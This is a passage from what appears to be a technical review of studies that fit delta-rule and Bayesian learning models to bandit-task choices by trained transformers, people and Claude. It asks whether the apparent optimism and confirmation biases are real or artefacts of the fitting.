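where $m_i$ is the estimated payoff of machine $i$ and $s_i$ the uncertainty of that estimate, as a standard deviation. A positive $\varphi$ means that the player seeks out uncertain machines, which psychologists call directed exploration. The last term stands for perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever they paid. $H_i$ is a habit strength, and it follows

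$$H_i \leftarrow H_i + \alpha_h\,(I_i - H_i)$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the player has just chosen machine $i$ and 0 if not. This is itself a delta rule, but its target is the player's own choice, so it strengthens a habit after a loss as much as after a win.

The Kalman filter fit both groups best. For the networks, the best model added the habit term, and people's choices also required the uncertainty term. Tuzsus and colleagues compared the models using an information criterion that, like BIC, penalises flexibility. They also checked how often simulations from the full model, fitted to each player, matched that player's actual choices. The median match was 79% of trials for the networks and 67% for people.

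| Median fitted value | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on uncertainty, $\varphi$ | −0.23 | 1.32 |
| Weight on habit, $\rho$ | 16.6 | 9.66 |
| Inverse temperature, $\beta$ | 0.113 | 0.175 |

The habit weight is in payoff points, so for a typical network a fully formed habit counted as much as 16.6 extra points. The model multiplies every term by $\beta$, and with these medians the products are about 1.9 for networks and 1.7 for people, so habit had almost the same absolute effect on choices in both groups. The networks' habit weight is much larger than people's mainly because the networks' choices depended less on the estimated payoffs.

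The networks' slight aversion to uncertainty is harder to interpret. A Bayes-optimal player values information, so a negative $\varphi$ could mean that training stopped short of the optimum. It could also be an artefact of the task. The most uncertain machines are mostly those the player has not chosen lately, which also have the weakest habit, so the two terms can account for the same choices. Tuzsus and colleagues add that this kind of bandit confounds reward with uncertainty. When they simulated the fitted model by itself, it switched machines somewhat more often than either group did.

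Tuzsus and colleagues also found something resembling a much simpler strategy in the networks' memory states. A network's internal estimate of how well things were going correlated at 0.97 with the last reward, and switches came mostly when this estimate was low. They compare this to a rule of staying after a win and shifting after a loss, mixed with strong perseveration. The correlation alone does not favour that reading, because the updated estimate of a Kalman filter tracking one machine in this task also correlates with the latest reward at about 0.965. This happens because payoffs drift slowly and the noise is small compared with the range over which they wander.

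This comparison also had a gap, because none of its delta rules had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Those separate rates were the main subject of the study of Claude.

### Claude in the casinos

Schubert and colleagues ran three tasks that psychologists designed for people. In the basic one, the four-casino game described at the start, Claude v1.3 visited each casino 24 times. According to the prompt, every machine paid either 0.5 or 0 dollars "with different reward probabilities". After each choice, the software played the chosen machine, added the result to the list of earlier visits and sent Claude the longer prompt.

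In two casinos, one machine won with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. In the remaining two, both machines won with the same probability, 0.25 in one casino and 0.75 in the other, so on half the visits neither machine was better, whatever the prompt implied.

The researchers had to design the prompt carefully to get Claude to play above chance. The gambling story mattered because it let them state the possible payments and say that they were random. Claude favoured machines called I or U and avoided X, Y and Z, so they left out these letters and drew the others at random. They also set the sampling temperature to 0, so Claude always gave its most likely answer. The fitted model still uses a softmax, which treats Claude's choices as partly random, so the softmax's randomness mainly represents whatever the delta rule fails to predict.

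Averaged across 50 runs, the reward lost per choice, compared with choosing the better machine, fell from 0.09 on the first visit to a casino to 0.05 on the last. Schubert and colleagues fitted each run with two delta-rule models, one with a single learning rate and one with asymmetric learning rates. The asymmetric model fit better, with an average posterior probability of 0.93. Its learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. Schubert and colleagues call this an optimism bias, and people in the original experiment had shown a weaker version of it.

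Learning rates this far apart imply a strange learner. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and a machine's value starts at 0.5, one win raises the value to 0.94. A loss then lowers it only to 0.84, and it takes six losses in a row to bring it back to 0.5. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior goes to 0.67 after the win and returns to 0.5 after one loss.

The same rates distort long-run values. Under a delta rule with separate rates, the average value of a machine that wins with probability $p$ settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

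$$V^* = \frac{p\,\alpha^+}{p\,\alpha^+ + (1-p)\,\alpha^-}$$

With Claude's fitted learning rates, the estimated value settles at 0.96 for a machine that wins 75% of the time and at 0.74 for one that wins 25% of the time. Both estimates are too high, and they differ by less than half the real difference in win rates.

In the version published at the ICML conference in 2024, Schubert and colleagues identify the model as Claude-1.2 and give the two rates as 0.86 and 0.08. They also test Claude-2.1, Claude-3 Haiku, GPT-4, and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2, each before and after chat training. All seven of these models had a significantly higher rate for good surprises. So did Claude-1.2 in six variants of the game, with two, three or four machines per casino and different payments.

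In a regression on the four Llama-2 models, the gap between the two learning rates was 0.21 higher after chat training and 0.0043 lower for each extra billion parameters, a difference of 0.27 between the smallest and largest models. The models cover only two sizes from one family, so this result gives little basis for predicting the gap in other models.

### Outcomes of the machine not chosen

In half the casinos of the next task, Claude also saw what the other machine would have given. There were 16 casinos, each with its own series of prompts and 40 visits. Half were rich, with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and half were poor, with 0.4 and 0.1. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. Where the list reported both outcomes, it might say that Claude had played machine H and earned a point, and that machine E would have lost one. Claude did better with these fuller lists, losing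 0.02 per choice by the end of a casino, compared with 0.07 when the list gave only its own results.

The fitted model now had four learning rates, for good and bad surprises on the chosen machine and on the unchosen one. The rate was again higher for good surprises on the chosen machine, but higher for bad surprises on the unchosen one. In both cases the higher rate applied to outcomes suggesting that the choice was right, so Schubert and colleagues describe the result as a confirmation bias. They then merged the four rates into two, one for outcomes that confirm the choice and one for outcomes that contradict it. This simpler model won the comparison, with an average posterior probability of 0.92 over 24 runs.

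### Choices made by someone else

In six of the twelve casinos in the last task, the list mixed 40 of Claude's own visits with 40 on which "someone else" had played. The other player used both machines equally often. At the end, Claude lost 0.02 per choice in these casinos, compared with 0.07 in casinos where it had only its own results. People who had played the same task also lost 0.07 per choice at the end.

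The paper compared two models that both gave Claude's own visits separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. One model also used separate rates for the other player's visits, and the second used a single rate for them. The comparison favored the second model, so the paper concludes that the asymmetry disappears when the prompt implies no agency. For Claude's own choices, the fitted rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones.

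This is the weakest of the three model comparisons, at an average posterior probability of 0.77. With 240 choices, BIC gives the simpler model a probability of only 0.94 even if the extra learning rate doesn't improve the fit at all. The average of 0.77 means the extra rate did improve the fit in at least some runs, though usually by too little to justify the added parameter. Claude treated the other player's wins and losses more evenly than its own, but we can't conclude that it treated them exactly alike.

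### A transformer trained for the same games

To find out whether these patterns are mistakes, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers on each task. At the start of each training round, they drew each machine's win probability at random between 0 and 1. Each transformer received its last choice, the resulting reward, a time index, a code for the casino, and the extra information its task provides. After training, they froze the weights, ran the network on the same casinos as Claude, and fitted the same models.

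The trained transformers lost less reward than Claude or the human participants, and they showed the same three patterns. In the basic game, the model with asymmetric learning rates had an average posterior probability of 0.99. When both outcomes were shown, the reversal for the unchosen machine was even stronger than Claude's.

| Task | Models compared | Winner | Claude | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
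| Own outcomes only | One rate; two rates | Two rates | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Both outcomes shown | Four rates; two rates, for confirming and disconfirming news | Two rates | 0.92 | Two rates, no figure in the text |
| Some visits by another player | Four rates; three rates, one of them for the other player | Three rates | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The last two columns give the winning model's average posterior probability in the preprint. In the published version, the figures for Claude are 0.94, 0.93 and 0.78, and the 0.99 in the table is 0.97.

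### Whether the asymmetry is rational

From these results, Schubert and colleagues infer that asymmetric updating is rational in their tasks. They reason that networks trained this way approach the Bayes-optimal policy, and that since the trained networks update asymmetrically, an ideal player would too. On this view, the optimism that psychologists find in people may not be a bias.

Earlier support for the idea came from simulations that compared only delta rules. Schubert and colleagues describe work by Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, who found that optimistic learning rates are best when rewards are rare and pessimistic ones when rewards are common. The formula for long-run values shows why. The table gives the gap between the long-run values of a better and a worse machine for different ratios of the good-news rate to the bad-news rate.

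| Win probabilities | Ratio 4 to 1 | Equal rates | Ratio 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A wider gap makes the better machine easier to pick out. By this measure, optimism helps in the poor casinos and hurts in the rich ones, and the tasks had equal numbers of each. In the basic game, when the machines differ, they win with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and equal learning rates separate them best. The delta-rule argument therefore gives no reason to expect optimism across these tasks, and the case that optimism is rational depends on the trained transformers.

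A Bayesian learner responds to wins and losses at the same rate, so the pattern that the two-rate model detects in a Bayes-optimal player's choices cannot be a bias in the player's estimates. The next section explains how a player with unbiased beliefs can still produce this kind of fit.

The Bayes-optimal player can be described exactly in the task that shows both outcomes. The player learns the same amount whichever machine it picks, so it has no reason to explore, and it has seen both machines equally often. With a uniform prior, it therefore chooses the machine with more wins so far, counting wins and losses on both machines in the same way. If the transformer came close to this player, its confirmation bias is an artifact of the fit; otherwise, the result is not evidence about what is rational. Schubert and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by fitting the four learning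 rates to a simulated Bayes-optimal player, but they fitted only the transformer.

It is also unclear which optimum the transformer approached in the basic game. The paper's formula for the objective weights all rewards equally, but the training loss discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.8 per trial. The casinos came up in random order, so a player waits four trials on average to return to the same one. Averaged over the possible waits, a reward on the next visit counts half as much as a reward now, a reward on the visit after that counts a quarter as much, and so on. All later visits to a casino together therefore count about as much as the present one. A player with this objective gains little from testing an unfamiliar machine and has good reason to stay with one that has just paid. Such a player may be Bayes-optimal for its training and still explore much less than one trying to win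 the most money over 24 visits.

### What the comparison left out

Schubert and colleagues use patterns in fitted learning rates to infer how the models learn. They say it is unclear whether the link is causal, because another process could be producing the patterns. They also note that experiments with people have not so far supported any rival interpretation.

The published version proposes two tests. Researchers could disable the neurons that encode negative prediction errors from trial to trial and see whether the optimism grows, or swap the activity of the neurons for positive and negative errors and see whether the optimism turns into pessimism. Either result would be much stronger evidence than a fit. But both tests assume that the network has such neurons. A transformer that compares the total wins and losses listed in its prompt would have none, so the researchers would first have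 to rule out that method. They would also need access to the network's internal activity, which the interface they used for Claude does not provide.

The list of models they fitted is short. The appendices describe two for each task, and every one of them is a delta rule with constant learning rates and a softmax. A footnote in the published version mentions that other researchers have modelled people in such tasks with Bayesian learners and with drift-diffusion models, which describe a choice as evidence building up to a threshold. Schubert and colleagues fitted neither. They also left out:

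- a delta rule whose learning rate declines with the number of pulls, which would match the Bayesian estimates exactly for the machines that trained the transformer;
- a Kalman filter, the learning rule that won for both networks and people in the drifting bandit;
- any term for perseveration, or for the attraction of a less familiar machine;
- a rule with no learning rate at all, such as staying after a win and switching after a loss.

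They also do not report simulations in which the fitted models play by themselves, a check that Wilson and Collins insist on. A learner that needs six straight losses to undo the effect of one win should behave recognisably when it plays alone, and its behaviour could easily have been compared with Claude's 50 runs.

The transformer's figure of 0.99 therefore means that two constant learning rates describe its choices better than one does. A Bayesian model would have had an advantage in this comparison, because under a uniform prior its learning rates follow from the number of pulls and only the inverse temperature has to be fitted. The two-rate model has three parameters. With 96 choices, its BIC penalty would be about 9.1 points larger, so the Bayesian model would have the better BIC in any run where its log-likelihood came within 4.5 of the two-rate model's.

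## How an unbiased learner comes to look biased

Schubert and colleagues fitted delta rules to networks and people whose actual learning algorithms were unknown. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted the same kind of model to simulated players that learn by exact Bayesian inference. The fitted learning rates were asymmetric, although the players gave good and bad news equal weight.

This matters for people as well as networks. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* concludes that learning rates estimated across contexts and species generally show the asymmetry, and that it leads learners to expect too much reward. If fitting a Bayesian player gives the same asymmetry, the fit alone cannot show that a learner expects too much reward.

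### A Bayesian player with a fitted bias

In Godara's task, two machines pay out with fixed, unknown probabilities. After each choice, the player sees what both machines paid, as Claude did in the casinos that showed both outcomes. The optimal player therefore has no reason to explore and chooses the machine with the higher estimated payout.

For a uniform prior, Godara maps those estimates onto the falling-rate delta rule described earlier. The learning rate after $t$ trials is $1/(t+3)$ for both wins and losses, so it drops to 1/27 after 24 trials.

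Godara then fitted Q-learning, which in this literature means the delta rule with a softmax, to the Bayesian players, using four constant rates. The fitted rates showed the same confirmation bias as Claude's. Palminteri and colleagues had found this bias in people in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), and Godara plots the rates fitted to their participants beside those of the Bayesian players. Godara lists no numbers for either set, so the direction of the bias is easier to compare than its size.

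### From a falling rate to a biased one

A Bayesian player estimates each machine's win probability and sees only the outcomes of its own pulls. The first win on an untried machine moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.67, a learning rate of 1/3. After eight wins in nine pulls, the estimate is 0.82, and a loss moves it to 0.75, a learning rate of 1/12. A model with one constant rate for wins and another for losses cannot reproduce a rate that falls over time.

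The fit would give the higher rate to wins because a wrong rate for late wins hardly changes the predicted choices, while a wrong rate for late losses changes them a great deal. The fall in the learning rate doesn't by itself explain this, since a win on the tenth pull would also have counted at 1/12 and moved the estimate from 0.82 to 0.83. The table shows the effect on choices for a softmax with an inverse temperature of 10 and a second machine valued at 0.5. Each cell gives the new value of the first machine and, in brackets, the probability that the player stays with it. In the last two rows, all three learners start from 0.82.

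| Outcome on the first machine | Bayesian learner | Constant rate of 1/3 | Constant rate of 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on the first pull | 0.67 (84%) | 0.67 (84%) | 0.54 (60%) |
| Loss on the first pull | 0.33 (16%) | 0.33 (16%) | 0.46 (40%) |
| Win after 8 wins in 9 pulls | 0.83 (97%) | 0.88 (98%) | 0.83 (97%) |
| Loss after 8 wins in 9 pulls | 0.75 (92%) | 0.55 (61%) | 0.75 (92%) |

A learning rate of 1/3 is correct on a machine's first pull, whether the player wins or loses. On later pulls, that rate does little harm after a win, because the player was going to stay anyway, but it is badly wrong after a loss. A player who has found a good machine has many later losses on it and only one first pull, so the best compromise is a high rate for wins and a low one for losses.

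The same thing happens when the player sees both outcomes. Suppose machine A has won 12 of 20 trials and machine B has won 8, so the Bayesian estimates are 0.59 and 0.41. A then loses and B wins on several trials in a row. The Bayesian player stays with A for three of these trials and is indifferent after the fourth. A delta rule that starts from the same values and uses a learning rate of 0.3 for all outcomes prefers B after the first. With a rate of 0.3 for outcomes that confirm the choice and 0.05 for outcomes that contradict it, the delta rule stays with A for three trials and prefers B after the fourth.

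An unbiased constant learning rate could also imitate the Bayesian player in this task if it were tiny. At a rate of 0.001, old and new outcomes have nearly equal weight, so the machine with more wins almost always has the higher value. But the values would differ so little that firm choices would require an inverse temperature in the thousands. Fitting procedures usually discourage such high values. Schubert and colleagues put a gamma prior with parameters 1.2 and 5 on the inverse temperature. If the 5 is a scale, as is usual for this prior, the mean is 6, and raising the inverse temperature from 6 to 60 lowers the log prior probability by about 10 points. Godara does not report any limits on the inverse temperature, and the size of the spurious bias may depend on them.

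### Godara's explanation: fewer switches

Godara explains the asymmetry by how often a player switches machines, rather than by early wins and late losses as above. The paper analyses the case where both machines have the same payout probability $p$. Instead of simulating many players, it uses what physicists call a master equation to track how the probability distribution of the two values changes from trial to trial.

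A player switches less if the two values are far apart or if new outcomes barely change them. Confirmation bias pushes the values apart by raising the value of the chosen machine and lowering the other. Godara proves, under an approximation, that the long-run gap between the values grows with the bias unless $p$ is 0 or 1.

Bayesian learning works differently. Let $\Delta_t$ be half the average squared difference between the two values. With the learning rate $\alpha_t = 1/(t+3)$, it follows

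$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)^2\,\Delta_t + p(1-p)\,\alpha_t^2$$

The first term narrows the gap between the values, and the second, which comes from chance runs of wins and losses, widens it. Early on, the learning rate is high and the second term is larger. For $p = 0.5$, the typical gap (the square root of $2\Delta_t$) peaks at 0.25 after two trials and shrinks to 0.13 after 24.

By then the values hardly move. If the leading machine loses and the other wins on the next trial, the leader stays ahead, though the gap narrows from 0.13 to 0.09. An unbiased learner with a constant learning rate of 0.3 has a larger typical gap of 0.30, but the same outcomes put the other machine ahead by 0.09. When both machines win half the time, these outcomes occur on one trial in four.

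Godara also tried a cruder schedule, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 25 trials and 0.01 afterwards. Switching dropped suddenly when the rate changed and then rose slowly. This schedule and the Bayesian one are both unbiased, but they reduce switching as a confirmation bias does. In a model with only constant rates, a bias can account for the rare switches.

### People's choices and a proposed test

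Godara fitted four models to the choices of the people in the 2017 study. The table gives the averages across participants, and lower is better for both scores.

| Model | Free parameters | Negative log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimates | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| One constant rate | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
| Confirming and disconfirming rates | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
| Four constant rates | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

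The Bayesian model described most participants best by BIC, but the four-rate model did so without the penalty for parameters. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that a mixture of bias and falling learning rates may describe them better.

The caution is justified, because each BIC value comes from a fit to only 24 choices. The two-rate model gave each actual choice a typical probability of 0.75, against 0.67 for the Bayesian model. It lost only because, with so few choices, the BIC penalty for its two extra parameters outweighed its better fit. If its advantage per choice held over 48 choices, the two-rate model would win by BIC.

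Godara proposes adding a third machine at the end of the task to tell a biased learner from a Bayesian one, since the two make similar choices but hold different values. Suppose the first two machines each win half the time and a player has settled on one. A Bayesian player's estimate of that machine's value approaches 0.5. A biased player who learns at a rate of 0.3 from confirming outcomes and 0.05 from disconfirming ones has a long-run estimate of 0.86. The experimenter trains the player separately on a new machine that wins 70% of the time, then offers a choice between it and the machine the player had settled on. A Bayesian player should take the new machine, and a biased player should keep the old one.

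The training step is a problem if the biased player learns about the new machine by choosing it, because the same learning rates inflate its value too, to about 0.93, and both players then choose it. The experimenter would have to state the new machine's odds, or perhaps show someone else playing it.

### Habits that look like optimism

A learner can also look optimistic if it tends to repeat its choices. Suppose a learner with symmetric learning rates of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5 values machine A at 0.6 and machine B at 0.5. It also has a habit of choosing A, which adds 1.3 to the log-odds of that choice. A loses, so its value drops to 0.42, below B's. The learner still chooses A 71% of the time, compared with 40% if it chose on values alone.

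A delta rule without a habit term could match this only if the loss had raised A's value to 0.68. It comes closest with a learning rate of zero for losses. After a win, the habit and the value both favour staying, so a high learning rate for wins fits well.

Kentaro Katahira described this artefact in 2018. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested it on simulated learners and on people. When the simulated learners had symmetric learning rates of 0.5 and a tendency to repeat choices, fitting a model with asymmetric rates and no habit produced an apparent bias towards good news. Conversely, learners with asymmetric rates and no habit appeared to have a habit when the fitted model allowed only symmetric learning. A hybrid model with both features recovered the true parameters in each case.

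They then ran the task online with 143 people for each type of feedback. The model with asymmetric rates and no habit term reproduced the familiar results, a bias towards good news when people saw only the outcomes of their own choices and a confirmation bias when they also saw the outcomes of the options they hadn't chosen. In the hybrid model, neither bias was statistically detectable when the habit built up gradually over many choices, but both remained when only the most recent choice counted. The 2017 study had considered a habit term with this short memory, which may be why it selected the asymmetric model. An analysis that assumed no particular learning rule also found no asymmetry.

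The reanalysis of older data gave less uniform results. In the 20 participants of the 2017 study, the bias disappeared when people saw only their own outcomes and became much weaker when they saw both. In data from Niv and colleagues, the asymmetry remained after the habit term was included, but it was a bias towards bad news.

People can also have a habit of alternating between choices. Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, studied a button-pressing task in which the best response changed often, and found that more people tended to alternate between buttons than to repeat. By the same reasoning as before, fitting a model that leaves out alternation could make this habit look like pessimism.

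The hybrid model can also make unbiased learners look biased. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran fitted a model of symmetric learning plus habit to people's choices in ten published experiments. They simulated 1,001 data sets per person from the fitted parameters, then fitted the hybrid model to the simulations. The fits showed a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, although the simulated learners had none.

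Much of the error has been traced to small data sets and to the prior on the strength of the repetition habit. The prior favours values near zero, so the fit underestimates the habit and accounts for the remaining repetition through the learning rates. In a separate recovery test, the usual procedure underestimated the habit's strength by 0.29 on average and overestimated the gap between the learning rates by 0.031. Without the prior, it underestimated the gap by a smaller amount.

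Their remedy is to count a bias as real only if it is larger than the bias that simulated symmetric learners with a habit show after the same fitting procedure. By this test, several reported biases are no longer convincing, but others hold up, and so does the average across studies. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), a reply to the criticism from habit, had also found that the bias shrinks when the model includes a habit that builds up gradually, but remains across the experiments taken together. So people probably do have some real asymmetry, and simple fits exaggerate it.

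### Learning rates that change during a gambling task

In *Learning From Success or Failure?* (Harada, 2020), 113 students made 100 choices from four decks of cards in the Iowa Gambling Task. Two decks pay large amounts but lose money on average, and two pay small amounts but gain money on average. In a model with constant learning rates, the fitted rate was clearly higher for good surprises than for bad ones, even though the model included a term for the tendency to repeat choices.

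Harada then let each rate change from trial to trial:

$$\alpha^{\pm}_{t+1} = \eta^{\pm}\,|\delta_t| + (1-\eta^{\pm})\,\alpha^{\pm}_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the latest prediction error and $\eta^{\pm}$ sets how strongly its size affects each rate. Averaged over the task, the two rates no longer differed ($p = 0.94$).

This agrees with Godara's argument that constant rates can create a bias, but it is weaker support than it seems. In Harada's model, the rates rise after large surprises, whereas the Bayesian rate for a stable machine falls whatever the outcomes. Both of Harada's rates also follow the same series of errors, so they can differ only through $\eta$ and their starting points. The averages of the two rates had a correlation of 0.97 across students. A model built this way can show little bias. Some students' choices were also closer to the model with constant rates.

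### When a biased learner earns more

Asymmetric rates, which have so far appeared as an error in the fit, can also be useful to a simple learner. In *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated games of 4 to 1,024 trials in which the learner saw the outcomes of both machines. They compared three delta rules: one with a confirmation bias, one with a small constant rate, and one whose rate falls as $1/t$.

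When the players always took the higher-valued machine, the falling rate earned about 0.2% more than the biased rule. When choices were noisy, the biased rule earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more at inverse temperatures of 10, 5 and 3.3. The biased rule also beat the best single constant rate in noisy games where the payout probabilities reversed or drifted.

In one of their examples, the better machine wins 65% of the time and the worse one 35%. With a learning rate of 0.35 for confirming outcomes and 0.15 for disconfirming ones, a player who keeps choosing the better machine comes to value the two at 0.81 and 0.19. At an inverse temperature of 5, a player with those values chooses the better machine on 96% of trials, compared with 82% for a player with the true values.

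The bias can also keep a player on the worse machine. A player who settles there values it at 0.56 and the better machine at 0.44. With more extreme learning rates of 0.45 and 0.05, those values become 0.83 and 0.17, and the player is unlikely to switch. Consistent with this, Lefebvre and colleagues found that a moderate bias led to better choices in this example than no bias or a severe one.

Godara attributes such findings, including those of *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, to comparisons that assume constant learning rates. That does not fully explain the paper's result, because Lefebvre and colleagues also included the falling rate in their comparison. The benefit they found depends more on noise in the choices. Doubling the inverse temperature would separate the choices as effectively as doubling the gap between the values,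 so an unbiased learner that could make its choices less noisy would gain nothing from the bias. Lefebvre and colleagues present the bias as useful to learners whose decisions have limited precision.

Cazé and van der Meer showed in 2013 that when a learner sees only its own outcomes, the payout probabilities determine whether optimism or pessimism earns more, as with the rich and poor casinos. Harada's task appears to favour pessimism. Students tended to score about 134 lower, on an average of 2,399, when their fitted learning rate for good news was an extra 0.1 higher relative to their rate for bad news.

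### The three patterns in the trained transformer

The meta-trained transformer of Schubert and colleagues would gain little from this kind of protection. They gave it a bonus for random choices but reduced the bonus to zero over the first half of training, so it no longer discouraged firm choices after that. The artefacts are therefore a more likely source of the transformer's asymmetric rates, though they account for the rates better in some of the three tasks than in others.

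The falling rate explains the confirmation bias, found when the transformer saw both outcomes, better than it explains the other patterns. Godara simulated nearly the same situation, with two machines, both outcomes visible and the uniform prior that Schubert and colleagues used for training. The transformer had a stronger bias than Claude and lost less reward. Both differences would make sense if the transformer were closer to the Bayesian player, but they don't prove it, because Godara's players had 24 trials and the transformer had 40 visits, with someone else choosing on half of them.

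The optimism bias found when the transformer saw only the outcomes of its own choices may also be an artefact, but this is untested. The early and late losses in the table would produce such a bias. However, the table assumes a player who chooses only by estimated value, while the optimal player in this task also explores. A player who values information may leave a well-tested machine after a loss to try a less familiar one, which would raise the fitted rate for losses. Godara says a similar analysis is possible for this case but analyses only the case where the transformer saw both outcomes.

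Nobody has shown that either artefact explains the third pattern, in which the asymmetry disappeared for outcomes that someone else obtained. Neither Godara nor Sugawara and Katahira simulated such trials. Arguably, a Bayesian player would show the pattern anyway. When the player chooses for itself, it mostly pulls the machine it prefers, so a win usually confirms its preference and a loss contradicts it. The other player pulled both machines equally often, so its wins came from the first player's preferred machine about as often as its losses did. If the fitted rate is high for confirming outcomes and low for contradicting ones, the other player's wins and losses would then get similar rates. A simulation could easily check this.

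A habit of repeating choices could contribute to all three patterns, since the fitted models have no habit term. An optimal network may break ties in any way, including by repeating its last choice, and ties are common when the player sees both outcomes. If each machine wins half the time, the probability that their win counts are equal is 0.38 after two trials and 0.18 after ten. Without a habit term in the model, repeated choices at these ties would look like evidence of bias.

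Vidal-Perez and colleagues devised a test for people that could be adapted to the transformer. Researchers would fit a Bayesian player with a habit term to the network's choices, simulate that player many times on the same casinos, and fit the asymmetric models to the simulations. Only the transformer's asymmetry beyond that of the simulated players would need another explanation.

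## Whether the argument carries over to pretrained language models

Schubert and colleagues found similar fitted learning rates in Claude v1.3 and in a transformer they had trained only on bandits. The argument that meta-training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour covers only the bandit-trained transformer. It assumes that the training and test tasks come from the same distribution, that the training objective matches what the test measures, and that training reaches its optimum. Anthropic trained Claude to predict text and then trained it further, so each assumption needs to be checked again for Claude.

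### Text as a mixture of sources

Predicting the next word of a document has something in common with predicting the next outcome of an unknown slot machine. Hidden features of the document, such as its subject, format and author, affect every word in it, and a network that works them out early makes better predictions later. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a formal model. Each document begins with a draw of a hidden concept $\theta$ from a prior, and a hidden Markov model whose jump probabilities depend on $\theta$ then produces the words:

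$$p(o_1, \dots, o_T) = \int p(o_1, \dots, o_T \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

This is the same mixture as in the meta-training argument, with documents in place of bandit rounds. The theorem still applies, so the predictor with the lowest log-loss is the posterior predictive.

A prompt that teaches a task by example doesn't look like an ordinary document. One prompt from Xie and colleagues pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", then stops after Marie Curie's name. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a jump from "German" to another person's name is improbable under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues proved that a Bayesian predictor can still identify the right concept. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly $\exp(n r)$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example.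 If $r$ is −0.5, ten examples reduce this relative weight to less than 1%. $r$ is negative when each example adds more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples.

The theorem concerns the most likely answer after many examples. It doesn't specify the probabilities along the way, which distinguish a falling learning rate from a constant one.

The argument also assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents, and both learned from examples in the prompt. Larger transformers did this more accurately than smaller ones, even though their pretraining loss was the same. A low pretraining loss is therefore weak evidence that a network learns from its prompt near-optimally. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation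 Steering*, a 2025 paper that offers a Bayesian account for large models, notes that the earlier accounts came from toy domains.

### The missing prior over slot machines

Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept is one the network was trained on. Internet text probably includes sequences that resemble slot-machine results, such as sports records, logs of dice rolls, simulation output and stories about gamblers. These sources imply different priors. The order of wins and losses usually doesn't matter in simulation output, but a novelist may end a losing streak to serve the plot. Nobody knows how much of each kind a model was trained on, or which kind a casino prompt most resembles.

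When a network is trained only on bandits, researchers know the training distribution, so they can calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction after, for example, ten wins in a row. They can't do this for a language model, and almost any single prediction it makes is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

Pretraining also gives little incentive to get these predictions exactly right. After one win on an untried machine, a delta rule with a rate of 0.3 had an extra log-loss of 0.0006 on the next outcome. If one token in a million records such an outcome, correcting the error would lower the average loss by $6 \times 10^{-10}$. For a network trained only on bandits, errors like this would add to the loss in every round.

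### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose pretraining did produce an ideal predictor of text. When the next token in a prompt is a choice between machines, it would give each machine the probability that the player in such a text would pick it. If people in these texts return to a machine after one lucky win, the predictor should too. Its choices would show human biases because it predicts people accurately. In Ortega and colleagues' example, copying the demonstrator led to Thompson sampling because the demonstrator was an expert who knew the payout rates, whereas most writers don't know them.

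The sampling settings change the policy further. If a model gives machine A a probability of 0.6 and the researcher sets the temperature to 0, the software picks A every time. The resulting policy doesn't faithfully imitate the players in the text, and nobody trained it to maximise reward.

Developers then change the objective. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement training makes answers with high scores more likely. A common form of reinforcement training maximises the score minus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the earlier model. Its optimum is

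$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, \exp\!\big(R(a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $p(a)$ is the earlier model's probability for answer $a$ and $R(a)$ is the score. If the earlier model picks B 30% of the time, and B scores 1 and A scores 0, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the new model picks B 76% of the time. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with $p$ as the prior, but the exponentiated score has replaced the likelihood, and a high score from a human rater is not evidence about a slot machine. Reinforcement training on bandits with a known payout distribution would be meta-training in the earlier sense. Training on other tasks gives no guarantee for bandits.

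### A test that needs no prior

One way around the unknown prior is to test a property that every Bayesian learner of a certain kind must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which says that a learner's prediction must not change on average when the learner fills in missing data from its own predictions:

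$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

If a learner starts with a uniform prior over a machine's win probability and sees one win, it predicts a win on the next pull with probability 2/3. To predict the pull after that, it averages over the possible outcomes of the next pull. A win, with probability 2/3, would raise the prediction to 3/4, and a loss, with probability 1/3, would lower it to 1/2, so the average is still 2/3. If the average were different, the learner would have gained information without observing another pull.

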